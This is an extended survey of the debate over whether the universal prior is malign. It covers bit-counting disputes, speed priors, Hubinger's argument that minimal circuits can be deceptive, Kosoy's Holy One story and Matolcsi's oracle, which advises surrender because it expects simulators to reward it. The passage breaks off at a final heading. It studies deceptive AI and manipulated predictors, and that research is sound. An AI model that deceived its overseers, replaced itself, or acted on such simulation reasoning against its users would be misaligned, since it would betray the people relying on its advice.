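In 2021 Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, argued that the agents could not deliberately control any output channel. He pictured the universal machine as a Turing machine that simulates the universe on its work tapes and prints its predictions on a separate output tape. The machine can write on the output tape but never read it, so nothing on that tape affects the universe. Even a complete theory of physics would therefore give the agents no evidence of what the machine prints.

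For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, there is an equally weighted machine that prints a 0 there. Cohen considered a small machine with ten states, two work tapes and an input tape. It has 80 output instructions, one for each combination of state and symbols read. If each instruction is "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing", there are 3^80 possible sets of instructions, or about 10^38. Inhabitants trying to identify the right set would have to guess about 127 bits. Cohen pointed out that no amount of intelligence would improve their guess, because they have nothing to learn from.

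Cohen also doubted that agents with goals would make such a bet. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.9 for certain and another pays 0 or 1 with equal chance. A sensible player takes the first, rather than tossing a coin and then acting as if the second were sure to pay 1. Cohen thought that Christiano's agents had to do something like tossing the coin at each stage, when they guessed how their universe is read out and when they staked resources on the guess. Each departure from sensible behaviour might take only a few bits to specify, but he argued that together they meant the agents' pursuit of their goals explained very little of what they did.

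He also did not think that agents should expect a simple output channel. If their universe has a lot of weight after a long run of correct predictions, it is presumably among the simplest programs that print that data. A much simpler program could produce an output read from a plain, regular spot. So the inhabitants should expect the output to depend on the most complicated features of their world, which are hard to rearrange.

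### Christiano's beacons

Christiano replied with a story told from the agents' point of view. In it, our descendants spread through the universe and discover that its physics is a Turing machine with 22 states, which would take about 284 bits to write out by the plain method used earlier. They simulate vast numbers of other civilizations and learn that perhaps one in a million uses something like Turing machines to define a universal prior. That fraction corresponds to 20 bits, the low end of Xu's range for the choice of machine. They begin to suspect that they exist in the imagination of someone reasoning about such a prior, and they devote a tiny share of their resources to influencing that person.

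The agents then write their chosen sequences in places that a short rule might pick out. To do this, they might run experiments at energies that never occur naturally or build enormous numbers of cameras, though they never learn whether any of it worked.

This civilization has to guess, as Cohen said it would. Christiano accepted Cohen's mathematics but not the conclusion, because the intended generator faces the same odds. If nobody can know whether a machine prints a 0 or a 1, that halves the weight of both the agents' rule and the camera's rule. The comparison depends on which rule has the larger share of all the ways to read bits out of a universe.

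Christiano illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose that a fraction 2^-1000 of all reading rules picks out one camera on Earth, while a fraction 2^-600 picks out the highest-energy events in the universe. A civilization that controls those events has an advantage of 400 bits, even though its chance of guessing correctly is tiny. He added that none of the 3^80 sets of instructions in Cohen's example would read a camera, because that would require many extra states.

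In a Game of Life universe, the camera's data might sit on a hard drive as magnetized spots, each a large arrangement of cells moving through the grid. A program would need a lot of code to find and decode them, but the inhabitants could instead put the data into the successive values of a single cell. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe a rule for reading the camera that Christiano could not beat with a simpler rule for reading something the civilization controls. He saw only two advantages for the camera, both small. It comes earlier in history, and it exists in a world with less going on, so a vague rule such as "find an interesting structure" has fewer wrong structures to pick out.

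Uncertainty about which signal a program will read as 0 and which as 1 also hinders the agents less than one might expect. Suppose the data so far is 010…011 and the agents want people to expect a 1 next. They send the whole string followed by a 1, using photons of one frequency for 0 and another for 1. If a program decodes the frequencies the wrong way round, it prints 101…100 and then a 0. That output doesn't match the data, so the program drops out of the mixture and does not push anyone towards the wrong prediction.

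Cohen conceded that he had been wrong to treat the inhabitants as completely ignorant of their output. They do know one thing about it, he wrote, which is that it probably has a short description given their world. If they write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere, programs that contain them become more likely to print it. He still thought their control would be very slight and imprecise.

They also disagreed about the 7 bits. Cohen compared acting with 1% probability to buying a $100 pair of shoes with 1% probability. The expected price falls to $1, but the buyer gets the shoes only one time in a hundred. Christiano replied that the agents' benefit does not fall in proportion to their chance of acting. If the agents have 1,000 times the weight of the intended generator, they hold 99.9% of the combined weight. If they halve their chance of acting, they still hold 99.8%. So agents whose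 description is X bits shorter could act in only about one world in 2^X and still match the intended generator's weight. This reply assumes the large lead that Cohen disputed.

### A program that looks for important decisions

Cohen's remaining objection, which didn't depend on what the inhabitants can know, was that someone could write the importance update straight into a program. The program would search possible worlds for the data that people use in important decisions and print samples of it. It would save as many bits as the agents do by ignoring unimportant data, but it would contain no agents who could later betray anyone. Christiano had answered this in 2016 by arguing that describing the prior within itself would make the program longer. Cohen thought that the agents' universe would also need a similarly longer description, because it would have to give rise to the same computation.

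This direct program is a separate rival from the intended generator. On Cohen's account, the agents and the direct program need the same number of bits to pick out our camera among important sequences, so those bits cancel. The comparison then depends on which of the two can specify the list of important sequences in fewer bits. Christiano agreed that much depends on the answer. If the agents need fewer bits, they control every important prediction, and if they need more, they might capture a few at most.

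Cohen then estimated the bits for each part and gave ranges for where his estimates might end up after an hour's thought.

| Part | Cohen's estimate in bits | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| Output has not started before they emerge | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to send important sequences | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive later | 5 | 1–12 |
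| Total for deceptive agents | 96 | |
| Direct program without agents | 30 | 18–100 |

On these figures, the direct program is 66 bits shorter, so it has nearly 10^20 times the weight of the deceptive agents. After Christiano questioned the third item, Cohen lowered it to 25 bits, reducing the gap to 51 bits.

Christiano objected to the form of the comparison. Because the direct program scans many possible worlds for something, he thought it should be compared with another scanning program, one that looks for patterns that agents might build in order to be found. That program replaces the first three rows of the table. It might also avoid most of the fourth if it looks for a kind of pattern that hardly ever appears unless someone is trying to send a message. He found it extremely likely that such a program would be shorter than one that looks for important decisions. The last two rows imply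 that only one civilization in a million would try to influence the prior and then deceive, which Christiano called surprisingly low but not totally indefensible.

Cohen accepted that a scan for beacons would save a significant number of bits, but he said the program would still need rules for which beacon takes precedence when there are several and for turning a physical pattern into a string of bits. He tentatively thought the two scanning programs would be within 8 to 15 bits of each other, and he asked Christiano why the scan for beacons should be so much simpler.

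The bit counting ended there without agreement, and either description could still turn out to be the shorter one. If the scan for beacons is 15 bits shorter and only the 5 bits for deception are added, the agents' description is 10 bits shorter than the direct program and has about a thousand times its weight. If the scan is 15 bits longer and both decisions count in full, the agents' description is 35 bits longer. Christiano had earlier called the quantitative question a "blow-out" in the agents' favour. His main doubt was whether any advanced civilization would be motivated to try.

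## Whether the agents could know enough and would bother

### Studying a prior that no program can run

A civilization that wants to steer the universal prior has to find people who rely on it and learn which of their decisions matter. In Christiano's story, it does both by simulating other universes. In an August 2024 post listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist asks what such a simulation could contain, since no computer can run the universal prior.

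If the people making predictions live in a universe whose computers can do things ours cannot, they may have the true universal prior, but no program can simulate that universe. If they live in a computable universe, a program can simulate them, but they must rely on a computable procedure that only resembles the prior. In nostalgebraist's view, the agents therefore cannot reason about the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it, and may have no influence over the computable procedures they can reason about.

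Speed is one obstacle to the agents influencing a computable procedure. They can affect the procedure only if it runs the program that contains them. So when they simulate the people who use the procedure, their simulation includes the procedure running a copy of their own universe, and that copy eventually includes the same simulation again. Each layer also has to compute irrelevant galaxies and rival programs, so each copy runs far more slowly than the one around it. By the time the simulation shows the procedure reading something from the agents' universe, that moment in their own history is long past, and they can no longer change what they wrote.

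The agents might get ahead of the simulation by guessing. They could reasonably assume that a channel the procedure has read once will be read again. But to decide what to write there, they would need to forecast the users' world over an extremely long period.

The other obstacle is that people choose procedures for their usefulness. Anyone who needs an answer in finite time has to cut off or penalize programs that run too long. The agents' program computes a whole universe before it prints anything relevant, so a practical procedure would give it hardly any weight.

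Both obstacles come from a more general doubt. The agents are one item in a collection that a search goes through. If one item could predict the search well enough to steer it, there would be little need for the search, because one could consult that item alone. The argument for a malign prior therefore works only if understanding a prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. The post allowed that this might be true but complained that nobody had shown it.

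The 135-bit estimate for the agents' description indicates the size of this gap. There are 2^135 bit strings of that length, or about 4 × 10^40. If a user's computer divided its time equally among them, the agents' whole universe would get about one part in 4 × 10^40 of that time, and the agents would have to understand the user's situation with a fraction of that.

### Whether the gap exists

The main reply in the comments was that such gaps are everywhere, because algorithms that solve the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. The commenter compared the agents to one of ten experts advising a government. This expert can guess which signals officials will use to decide whom to trust, and act accordingly, without building a copy of the government and hiring copies of the other nine experts. Another reader objected that the other nine can make the same guesses. The commenter answered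 that this makes it an ordinary game of simultaneous moves, which some people play well.

Another commenter suggested a puzzle in which each participant knows different facts about a pyramid, such as its height or the areas of its faces, and everyone knows what kind of facts the others have. If all the participants are good at geometry, each can work out who is able to calculate the volume exactly and who can only put limits on it, without modeling anyone's thoughts. The commenter thought agents might similarly work out which kinds of universe are common and what their inhabitants would do, but called this speculative.

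The reply works against a brute-force predictor, which spends nearly all its time on programs that fail. The agents can ignore those programs. They need only the data that the camera records before the decision and some idea of what would sway its owners. But the commenter also accepted that the agents have to predict more efficiently than the procedure that contains them, so they would pose no threat to a predictor that already made the best possible use of its computing.

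Computing the camera's data is a separate problem for the agents. Christiano said in a 2018 exchange that the hardest part for them is probably data that only an exact simulation of history can predict well. He granted that, for this reason, the universal prior conditioned on real data might be benign. He thought this would not protect an AI that only reasons about the prior, because such an AI is no better than the simulators at telling whether a simulated history is exact.

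A universe's history may depend on a long list of random outcomes as well as its laws. Christiano told another reader that the agents could keep guessing these outcomes until they found a world where someone uses the prior to make momentous decisions, though he noted that his argument ignored the limits on their computing. The reader replied that those limits matter because telling which lists lead to such a world resembles telling whether a program will ever stop, which no general method can do. The agents therefore probably couldn't search through the lists.

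One commenter tried to show that agents can influence an audience without knowing anything about it. In the commenter's example, our universe is deterministic, a very short program computes it, and it has a centre we can reach by rocket. We leave a plaque there saying that the answer to all questions is Spongebob. Anyone who runs the program and looks at the centre after 10^1000 steps will find our message.

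This shows that inhabitants can affect what a short program prints. But the plaque doesn't match any camera's data, so the program that reads it would drop out of the mixture as soon as someone conditioned on real observations. To keep the program in, the agents would first have to write data that matches those observations, which requires knowledge that nostalgebraist doubts they can get.

### Approximations inside approximations

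The commenter who proposed the ten experts also argued that theorists can treat the agents as if they could compute the prior exactly, because capable agents would approximate it as well as they could and an idealized theory can ignore the remaining error.

In response, nostalgebraist pointed out that leaving out a small effect can completely change some problems, which physicists call singular perturbation problems. For example, a theory that ignores the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing gets the interaction between wing and air badly wrong, even though the layer takes up almost no space. The universal prior might be a similar case, because it contains programs whose inhabitants approximate it. Their approximation contains programs with a coarser approximation inside, and so on. Nobody has worked out whether the errors stay small along this series, and there may be no reason to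 expect even the first one to be small.

The commenter agreed that the malign prior argument would fail if the problem were singular, but thought it probably wasn't. Many chess programs have to model an opponent who is modeling them, and they play well even if they treat the moves deep in their search as random. A mathematical device called a reflective oracle can also answer questions about machines that may themselves consult it, by settling on probabilities that remain consistent when the machines act on them.

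Another participant doubted that agents could send a message through such a device. If a machine always does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the only consistent prediction is an even chance of each action, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the message might come out as random noise. The commenter replied that most situations are less symmetrical. If 2^100 actions were possible and only two were consistent, the device would still narrow the possibilities by 99 bits. The doubter asked for a formal model of the whole situation, and the thread ended without one.

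So the objection doesn't refute Christiano's argument, but it identifies an assumption in it. He compares the lengths of programs in bits and assumes that the agents have the resources to learn what they need.

### Whether anyone would be worth influencing

Mikulik had already suggested that, because the true prior is hard to use, almost no one would act on it, except perhaps an AI that reasoned about it abstractly and naively. Agents who agree have no obvious reason to put much effort into influencing it. Mikulik supposed that a few might do so by mistake, given how many programs there are.

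A later exchange under the 2024 post developed the point. If everyone lives in some program and uses something like the prior to work out which one, the would-be manipulators are in the same position as their victims. By sending deceptive messages, they use resources to help create a world where beings like themselves get deceived. If they all reason alike, they would all prefer that nobody sent such messages.

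The reply was that some users might naively estimate which universe they are probably in and act on the answer, without asking whether someone had arranged for them to reach it. Some mathematically possible worlds may be full of such people, who would be worth deceiving. On this account, the agents' motive depends on how many naive users they expect to find.

Xu suggests that because human reasoning is some evidence of how others reason, if we decide that the prior is malign and avoid it, other civilizations may do the same. Nobody would then gain by manipulating the prior, because nobody would be using it. Xu thinks this fails if civilizations in some universes don't see the danger or can't coordinate. For instance, a civilization with vast computing power might start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone discovered the idea.

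The refusal is also unstable, because if nobody manipulates the prior, using it becomes safe, and if people go back to using it, manipulation becomes worthwhile again. In the 2024 exchange, nostalgebraist proposed that the same reasoning could lead to a better outcome, in which everyone uses the prior and nobody tampers with it, because a civilization that chose to tamper would expect its counterparts to do the same. The other participant accepted this as possible. Either arrangement fails if enough civilizations make choices that are not linked in this way.

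### Cost, rivals and randomization

Even if there are users to influence, the agents might prefer to use their computing for other things, such as simulating happy copies of themselves. The LessWrong user X4vier made this objection in June 2018. The agents would have to simulate many universes to learn which ones they care about and where people use the prior for momentous decisions. They might also have to study their own universe to decide where to write. In return they would get what X4vier called "pretty measly influence", since rivals with other aims would be doing the same.

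Christiano replied that the agents can do the computation once and broadcast the result over many channels. He also argued that it doesn't matter if small universes lack the resources for this, as long as some inhabitants of very large universes care about small ones. Xu adds that the resources required are roughly fixed, while the number of universes to influence is large.

Christiano also used the point about rivals to argue that the prior is malign. If few agents are competing to influence the prior, a newcomer can gain a lot of influence with few resources. If the return is small because many agents are already competing, then agents already control most of the weight and the prior is malign. X4vier accepted this argument, but it assumes that agents would have the shorter description if they tried, and that a large enough share of them would value influence over the prior.

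Wyeth doubts the second assumption. He says a simulating civilization would have to care very much about influencing other mathematically possible universes, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. It would also need a lot of accessible computing power and might have to coordinate with other such civilizations. He thinks coordination could be hard, because computable civilizations have no exact way to reason about one another through the universal prior.

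Without coordination, the rivals' efforts might cancel. For every civilization that wants the camera's owners to choose one factory design, there could be another that wants the opposite. If they all expect this, they may not try. Xu answers that weight falls so steeply with program length that a single simple universe may dominate. Civilizations with different values would also care about different decisions, so few may compete over any given one.

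Xu's other answer concerns a hundred equally influential civilizations with conflicting aims. Each could try to exert influence with a probability of 1%, so that each gets a hundredth of the resources on average. If they choose independently, there is about a 37% chance that exactly one acts, a 37% chance that none does, and a 26% chance that two or more collide. They might do better if, by reasoning about one another, they agreed to act for some compromise among their values. Christiano expects such bargains to work, though he calls this a minority view.

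Cancellation would not make the forecasts reliable. If half the weight predicts that one factory will fail and half predicts that the other will, the mixture favours neither design, but it also loses the information that the intended generator would have supplied. The forecasts are safe only if agents expect their efforts to cancel and so don't try to influence them.

Xu raises the possibility of civilizations that don't care about decisions at all and simply want to predict well. They would concentrate on the versions of the prior that favour them, and could outpredict other programs even on unimportant questions. It is unclear whether this would be malign, though Xu notes that they might want to make our universe more predictable. He also wonders whether agents who take over one universe would use it to gain more influence over the prior, and so take over others. Because a program's weight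 falls exponentially with its length, he thinks this could have a strong effect or none.

People could also make the agents' task harder. One of Xu's proposals is to let precise historical data determine which universal machine defines the prior. Agents who cannot reproduce that history would not know whether the chosen machine favours their universe, and Xu estimates that knowing this saves them 20 to 30 bits. They would still save bits by ignoring unimportant data, however, because they can recognize an important decision without knowing the machine. The proposal also relies on two assumptions, that exact histories take a lot of computation to simulate in every universe and that civilizations favoured by different machines cannot pool their efforts.

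### A penalty for running time

The agents' universe is cheap in the universal prior because running time costs nothing. The speed prior changes this. In one common form, it divides each program's weight by the number of steps the program needs to print the data:

$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)} = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-(|p| + \log_2 t(p,x))}$$

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to print x. Xu thinks this could reduce the agents' share considerably, because they have to evolve, take control of their universe, discover its physics and simulate other universes before they can make useful predictions. But he adds that a universe with very fast agents might still dominate.

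The penalty is the logarithm of a program's running time, so a program that takes a million times as long as its rival has a penalty only about 20 bits larger. If the agents' description is 100 bits shorter than the intended generator's, their program still gets more weight unless it takes more than 2^100, or about 10^30, times as many steps.

The intended generator is slow too, since it computes our universe up to the camera. Suppose this takes 10^120 steps, which gives it a speed penalty of about 399 bits. A rough model of the camera's surroundings that takes only 10^15 steps would have a penalty of about 50 bits. If the rough model predicted the data equally well, it could be 349 bits longer than the intended generator and have the same weight. A speed penalty may therefore remove the intended generator along with the agents.

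The commenters under Wyeth's post reached this point when they discussed Solomonoff induction with a limit on running time. The sceptic noted that such a limit usually excludes our own universe as a hypothesis, because it is extremely wasteful of computing. That leaves any program that a brute-force search finds to predict well, which might be another, more efficient method of induction. The defender was content with that, since scientists also use approximations that need little computing.

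*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives a reason to doubt that a speed prior would remove the distant agents. In its example, people ask a predictor what a human in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. Aliens might have built many planets like Earth, which the post calls zoos, and might tamper with the messages written there. A hypothesis doesn't have to compute the aliens' whole universe, which would be slow. It can reason in general terms about how likely Earth is to be a zoo, and that reasoning can be both short and fast.

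One commenter objected that the reasoner would seemingly have to simulate the aliens to know what they would write, and saw no clear reason why a zoo with tampering should ever get more weight than an Earth without it. This objection is strongest against the idea that the aliens could steer the forecast precisely. General reasoning might make some tampering seem likely without revealing the message, which would make the forecast vaguer without pushing it towards any particular alien goal.

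### Whether the smallest circuit can contain an agent

The same post reports Christiano's view that neural networks are probably benign if every step of their computation needs a separately set parameter. Each extra step then lengthens the description, so computation carries a severe penalty. A circuit, which is a fixed arrangement of simple operations that each run once, has the same property because its size measures both the length of its description and the amount of computation it does.

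In *Open question*, a 2018 post, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can contain what he called a daemon. He imagined searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and relying on it in the future. The search might find a consequentialist that predicts well because it has realized that only good predictors survive, and that might use its predictions for its own ends under other conditions. Christiano didn't know whether this was a real problem, but he wanted a strong argument that it wasn't.

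There is an intuitive argument that the smallest circuit for a prediction task contains no daemon. A daemon needs parts that think about survival and its own goals, and these parts seem unnecessary for the predictions. Removing them would leave a smaller circuit that makes the same predictions, so the original was not the smallest.

The difficulty is removing the daemon. If its workings are scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell which parts do what, no efficient procedure can turn its circuit into a smaller one. A reader suggested that one might prove that every scrambled circuit has an unscrambled equivalent that is no larger, without having to find it. Some problems also involve agents, such as predicting what a schemer will do, and even the smallest circuit that solves them may have to contain one. Christiano expected to need an assumption that excludes such problems, and he doubted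 that anyone would find a clean definition of what it means for a circuit to contain a daemon.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that even the smallest circuit that solves a task can be deceptive. He assumes that the smallest circuit for some range of tasks works by searching for a solution. If that search produces a deceptive solution on one of the tasks, then it is possible to construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

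Xu explains the idea with a program that classifies images by first searching for a neural network and then running it. Such a program can be fast overall even if the network it finds is slow. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 images. A search of 1,000 steps finds a network that needs 50 steps per image, for a total of 6,000. A search of 10,000 steps finds a network that needs only 10 steps per image, for a total of 11,000. The shorter search is faster overall, but its network uses 40 more steps per image than necessary, and nothing in the outer penalty prevents it from using them for deception.

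One commenter pointed out that the proof uses no particular property of deception, so any other trait could take its place, and that the circuit doesn't have to perform a search. It only has to be the smallest circuit that performs well on average across all the tasks, and to behave deceptively on one of them. The proof thus shows that if the smallest circuit for a range of tasks is deceptive, so is the smallest circuit for some single task, but it does not show that deception arises in the first place. Another commenter denied that search is the most efficient way to solve the tasks people train current networks on.

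Someone else found the argument a reasonably convincing answer to Christiano's question, but still saw some hope. The deception might come from a learning process inside the circuit rather than from the preference for small circuits. If so, a training method could perhaps encourage any internal learning to penalize its own computation too.

The title of an April 2022 LessWrong post claimed that a prior combining speed and simplicity "is probably anti-deceptive". The speed and simplicity penalties do make up for each other's weaknesses. A penalty on length alone lets a short program deliberate indefinitely, and a penalty on time alone lets a program store its answers in huge tables. A program that plays a board game under both penalties would probably keep tables for the most common endings and calculate the rest.

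A deceptive program seems to need more time than an honest one because it has to check whether it is still in training. How much this protects against deception depends on how the prior penalizes running time. The speed prior's penalty is logarithmic, so a check that adds 1% to the running time adds only 0.014 bits, and a deceptive program of the same length as the honest one has 99% of its weight. With a penalty of one bit per thousand steps, the same check in a program of a million steps would add 10 bits and cut the program's weight by a factor of about a thousand. But that penalty would also add 1,000 bits for the honest program's million steps, and a cruder predictor might then outweigh both.

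## Whether trusting such hypotheses is a mistake

Suppose the agents exist, want influence and have the shorter description, so that they control most of the weight behind the camera's predictions. It still isn't obvious that trusting the hypotheses that contain them is a mistake. The universal prior weighs every program by the same fixed rule. If that rule favours programs in which someone simulates the camera, then perhaps someone is simulating it, and the camera's owners should expect interference.

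Cole Wyeth recalls in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that he used to think the universal prior was a sound way to form beliefs. If it gave real weight to simulators who might interfere, he thought, people should take them seriously too, and "attack" was the wrong word. A reader of Xu's post even welcomed the influence, arguing that a program for compressing photographs would work better if its prior already favoured leaves, wheels and rectangular buildings, which evolution and intelligent agents presumably produce in many universes. Someone who wants to hold the right values might also want to learn from agents elsewhere. The reply was that this could be an advantage for people who believe in moral facts.

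### A prior that does not expect to run on a computer

Wyeth changed his mind after conversations at a conference, mainly with Sam Eisenstat. He came to accept that Solomonoff induction is flawed because it has no bias towards data that reach a predictor. Anyone who makes predictions about our universe is part of it, so their data must come from some reasoner's sensors. The universal prior does not account for this, and treats a stream of data read from the inside of a star or a random dust cloud as a candidate like any other. The intended generator therefore needs bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a robot. The inhabitants of Adversaria, Wyeth's interfering universe, care only about decision makers, so they get most of that information without using extra bits.

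On Xu's figures given earlier, the agents' description was 135 bits longer than the intended generator's, before subtracting whatever they saved by ignoring sequences that don't matter to them. But the camera's owners already know that they are using its data for an important decision. If they could apply that knowledge equally to every hypothesis, the saving would cancel out and the agents' description would be the full 135 bits longer. On this account, the mistake is using a prior that leaves out something its users know.

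Wyeth compares the malign prior argument to an argument for God that he summarizes as "I think, therefore God exists." In that argument, a thinking being finds it surprising that it is not a rock, and concludes that a thinking creator with a personal interest in it must have made the world. His first reaction was that Occam's razor disfavours the creator and that Solomonoff induction would not be misled by the argument. He now thinks Solomonoff induction is more susceptible than people are, because getting its data from a robot looks like an unlikely coincidence that needs an explanation.

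Wyeth kept many of his doubts about the argument. It requires Adversaria to be simple and intelligent life to evolve there fairly quickly, because pointing to a very late moment in its history may take too many bits. A program could instead find the right moment using a definition of intelligence, but it would be simpler to use that definition to find the predictor in our universe directly. The people who use the prior must also be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately, or fear of its inhabitants will not affect what they do. Wyeth is also unsure whether the argument applies to the approximations that a real robot would have to use. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he isn't sure whether the question matters for AI alignment.

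### Bridge rules

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher whom Wyeth talked to, gives a more general account of what goes wrong in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The usual mathematical picture of an AI separates an agent from its environment, with observations and actions passing between them. The agent's hypotheses are about its own observations. Such a predictor is called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

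For a Cartesian predictor, a complete hypothesis needs both the laws of physics and bridge rules, which translate the state of the physical world into the predictor's observations. In Christiano's example, the bridge rules specify where the camera is and how it is wired. Kosoy calls the laws elegant and the translation "something monstrous". If simulators write the same data in an easily described form, such as the spins of electrons, the bridge rules can be much shorter. Kosoy supposes this might save 100 bits, which would make the simulation hypothesis 2^100 times as likely.

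Kosoy's towel example shows that bridge rules can distort reasoning even without any agents. Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. The AI could consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds as long as some pixel is lit, and that a constant of nature changes when they all go dark. A physicist would dismiss this because it makes the laws of the universe depend on one camera. Writing such an exception into a description of the whole universe would require specifying that camera among everything else that exists. But a Cartesian predictor's hypotheses are already about the camera's pixels, so adding the condition "all pixels black" takes only a few more bits.

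Filan asked why simulators count as attackers if they only simulate what happens anyway. Kosoy answered with the last step of Christiano's argument and a new example. The simulators might make the AI expect something horrible to happen unless it replaces itself with an AI they designed. By the time the forecast turns out to be false, the replacement is already running.

She also describes the problem as a failure of agreement. A theorem by Robert Aumann shows that two people who start from the same prior, and who know each other's current opinions on a question, cannot disagree about it. Cartesian predictors don't start from the same prior, because each one's prior is about its own observations. An AI can therefore become almost certain that it is in a simulation, while its user, looking at the same evidence, has no reason to believe this. The AI has made no error by its own rule, but the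 user has relied on a forecast that they would have rejected if they had known the reasoning behind it.

### The Holy One

Xu described the universal prior as strange, with an "unintuitive notion of simplicity", and hoped that a speed prior might help. In a review of his post, Kosoy argued that the strangeness is irrelevant and told a story without any Turing machines.

You wake up with no memories inside a chalk circle, surrounded by seven wizards. Their leader, El'Azar, calls you the Holy One. He says they have worked for thirty years on a spell to summon you, because creatures from the Abyss are about to break into their world, Bayaria. You are extremely intelligent, and the spell has given you a strong desire to help whoever summoned you. Soon you understand Bayaria's physics far better than its scholars do, and saving it looks easy.

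You still can't explain why you are the Holy One and not El'Azar, a milkmaid, or a clump of water in the sea. As a Cartesian reasoner, you want a theory of your own observations, and these depend on who you are. So you study which simple universes produce intelligent life and what their civilizations tend to do, which you call metacosmology. You find that many of these civilizations would simulate a world like Bayaria from the Holy One's point of view, and would store the simulation in the simplest physical form they could control. This explains none of Bayaria's laws particularly well, but it explains very well why you are the Holy One. You conclude that the simulators are your true summoners and start giving them what they want.

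Kosoy draws three conditions from the story. The reasoner must prefer simple explanations, be Cartesian, and be clever enough to work out metacosmology. Any powerful agent needs the first, so she expects the problem to affect speed priors and artificial neural networks as well as Solomonoff induction. Relying on an AI being too weak for metacosmology would be dangerous, because the protection would disappear as AIs improved. In 2016, commenting on Christiano's argument, she had already argued that the problem extends beyond exotic designs. A realistic AI has to predict an environment too complex for it to simulate, so it must reason abstractly about which worlds it might be in. She thought that if such an AI found that some alien superintelligence had strong reasons to simulate it, it would be rational for the AI to believe it was probably in such a simulation.

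Christiano was less worried about realistic cases. In an exchange with Kosoy under a different review of Xu's post, he said that a predictor which finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself uses its computing power terribly, and that its designers should want to avoid this anyway. Kosoy replied that the predictor can reason about what the attackers would do without running them, as the Holy One does, and that this needn't waste anything. Christiano agreed that this is better, but it still seemed wasteful to him to learn about the world by thinking about other agents who think about the world. He thought a better predictor would learn what those agents know and apply it directly.

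### Whether people would fall for it

A commenter on the review thought the story departs from human psychology when it gives the Holy One a general desire to help "whomever" did the summoning. In the commenter's view, people form several attachments at once, so the Holy One would come to want to help El'Azar, to help the summoner and to save the world. These aims usually coincide. If metacosmology made them conflict, the Holy One would feel torn and would probably choose the person in front of it over an abstraction. The commenter was confident that no argument of this kind could lead them to stab their family.

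Kosoy asked the commenter to imagine being highly confident that simulators will send the whole family to hell unless the stabbing takes place, and to heaven if it does. Surgeons already cut people open for their own good, and some people do extreme things because they believe in divine rewards. The commenter doubted whether such reasoning could be trusted at all, and so found it hard to imagine giving any argument about simulations more than 95% confidence. Kosoy attributed this to our ignorance of metacosmology, and suggested imagining that metacosmology explained the exact values of physical constants that nobody could otherwise explain.

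In Bayaria, positing simulators explains only why the observer is the Holy One. If it instead explained physical constants, that would be evidence everyone in that world could examine from their own position, and Kosoy thinks an AI would then be completely rational to reason about simulators.

The commenter also proposed that an AI with conflicting motives should halt and ask its supervisor, or that its designers should make it averse to revising its beliefs about the world because of such arguments. Kosoy compared the first idea to a confidence threshold. She argued that an AI that halts at every small conflict would never act, and that if its designers allow some margin, the simulators' lead is large enough to exceed it. She thought it might be possible to train an aversion, but not easy.

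Finally, the commenter asked whether Kosoy would side with the attackers if she studied metacosmology long enough, and if not, why an equally capable AI would. She answered that the argument's strength depends on who considers it, and that it is convincing to the Holy One but much less so to a milkmaid, whom attackers have little reason to target.

### Matolcsi's oracle

David Matolcsi, in a November 2024 post listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, argues that the universal prior does little of the work in Christiano's argument. His version replaces description lengths with a count of simulations. It has four premises:

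1. An advanced civilization can cheaply run many short simulations of an AI at the moment of an important decision, leaving out the rest of the world.
2. Some civilizations do this, and afterwards show the simulated AI good results if it advised what they wanted and bad results if it didn't.
3. The AI can estimate what such civilizations tend to want.
4. People choose between options by asking the AI which one is more likely to lead to some observable result.

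In his story, humanity has built an honest oracle and faces territorial demands from aliens. People ask the oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they fight, and if they give in. By ordinary reasoning, they would win the war and be glad they fought. But the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It also judges that human values are unusual among civilizations and that the aliens' values are more common, so most simulators would reward giving in. It therefore honestly advises surrender.

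The oracle needs to know little about the simulators, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the President would approve after a real war and a 20% chance that he would approve after a real surrender. The oracle is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and it expects 60% of simulators to reward surrender and 40% to reward war.

| | If real (1%) | If simulated (99%) | Oracle's answer |
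|---|---|---|---|
| Approval after war | 90% | 40% | 40.5% |
| Approval after surrender | 20% | 60% | 59.6% |

If the simulators were evenly split, their effects would cancel and war would be slightly ahead, at 50.4% to 49.7%. So the oracle's estimate of their preferences needs to be only slightly better than chance.

Several commenters doubted it could be even that good. One argued that the simulation hypothesis is compatible with anything, so it gives no evidence about what simulators want. Another pointed out that the simulators might be humans who had won the war and wanted to undo the aliens' trick. Matolcsi answered that a superintelligent AI could probably learn something about the distribution of simulators' values, perhaps by running simulations of its own. He added that nearly all simulators would like people to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want and does it.

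An infinite universe contains infinitely many real and simulated oracles, so nobody can compare their numbers without some way of weighting them. Matolcsi thinks the universal prior provides this weighting. Under it, one simulation in an easily described place can count for as much as a great many ordinary simulations in his story. He considers the debates about output channels and tiny universes mostly a distraction, since the argument can fall back on simulators in universes like ours. That version avoids many of the objections about bits, but it has to assume that simulators are numerous. He agrees that training is unlikely to produce such an oracle, and he presents the story mostly as a thought experiment.

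The dispute about whether the oracle is mistaken also appears in the story. A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good point if he existed, but it has only ever heard one sentence from him.

### Acting as if outside the simulation

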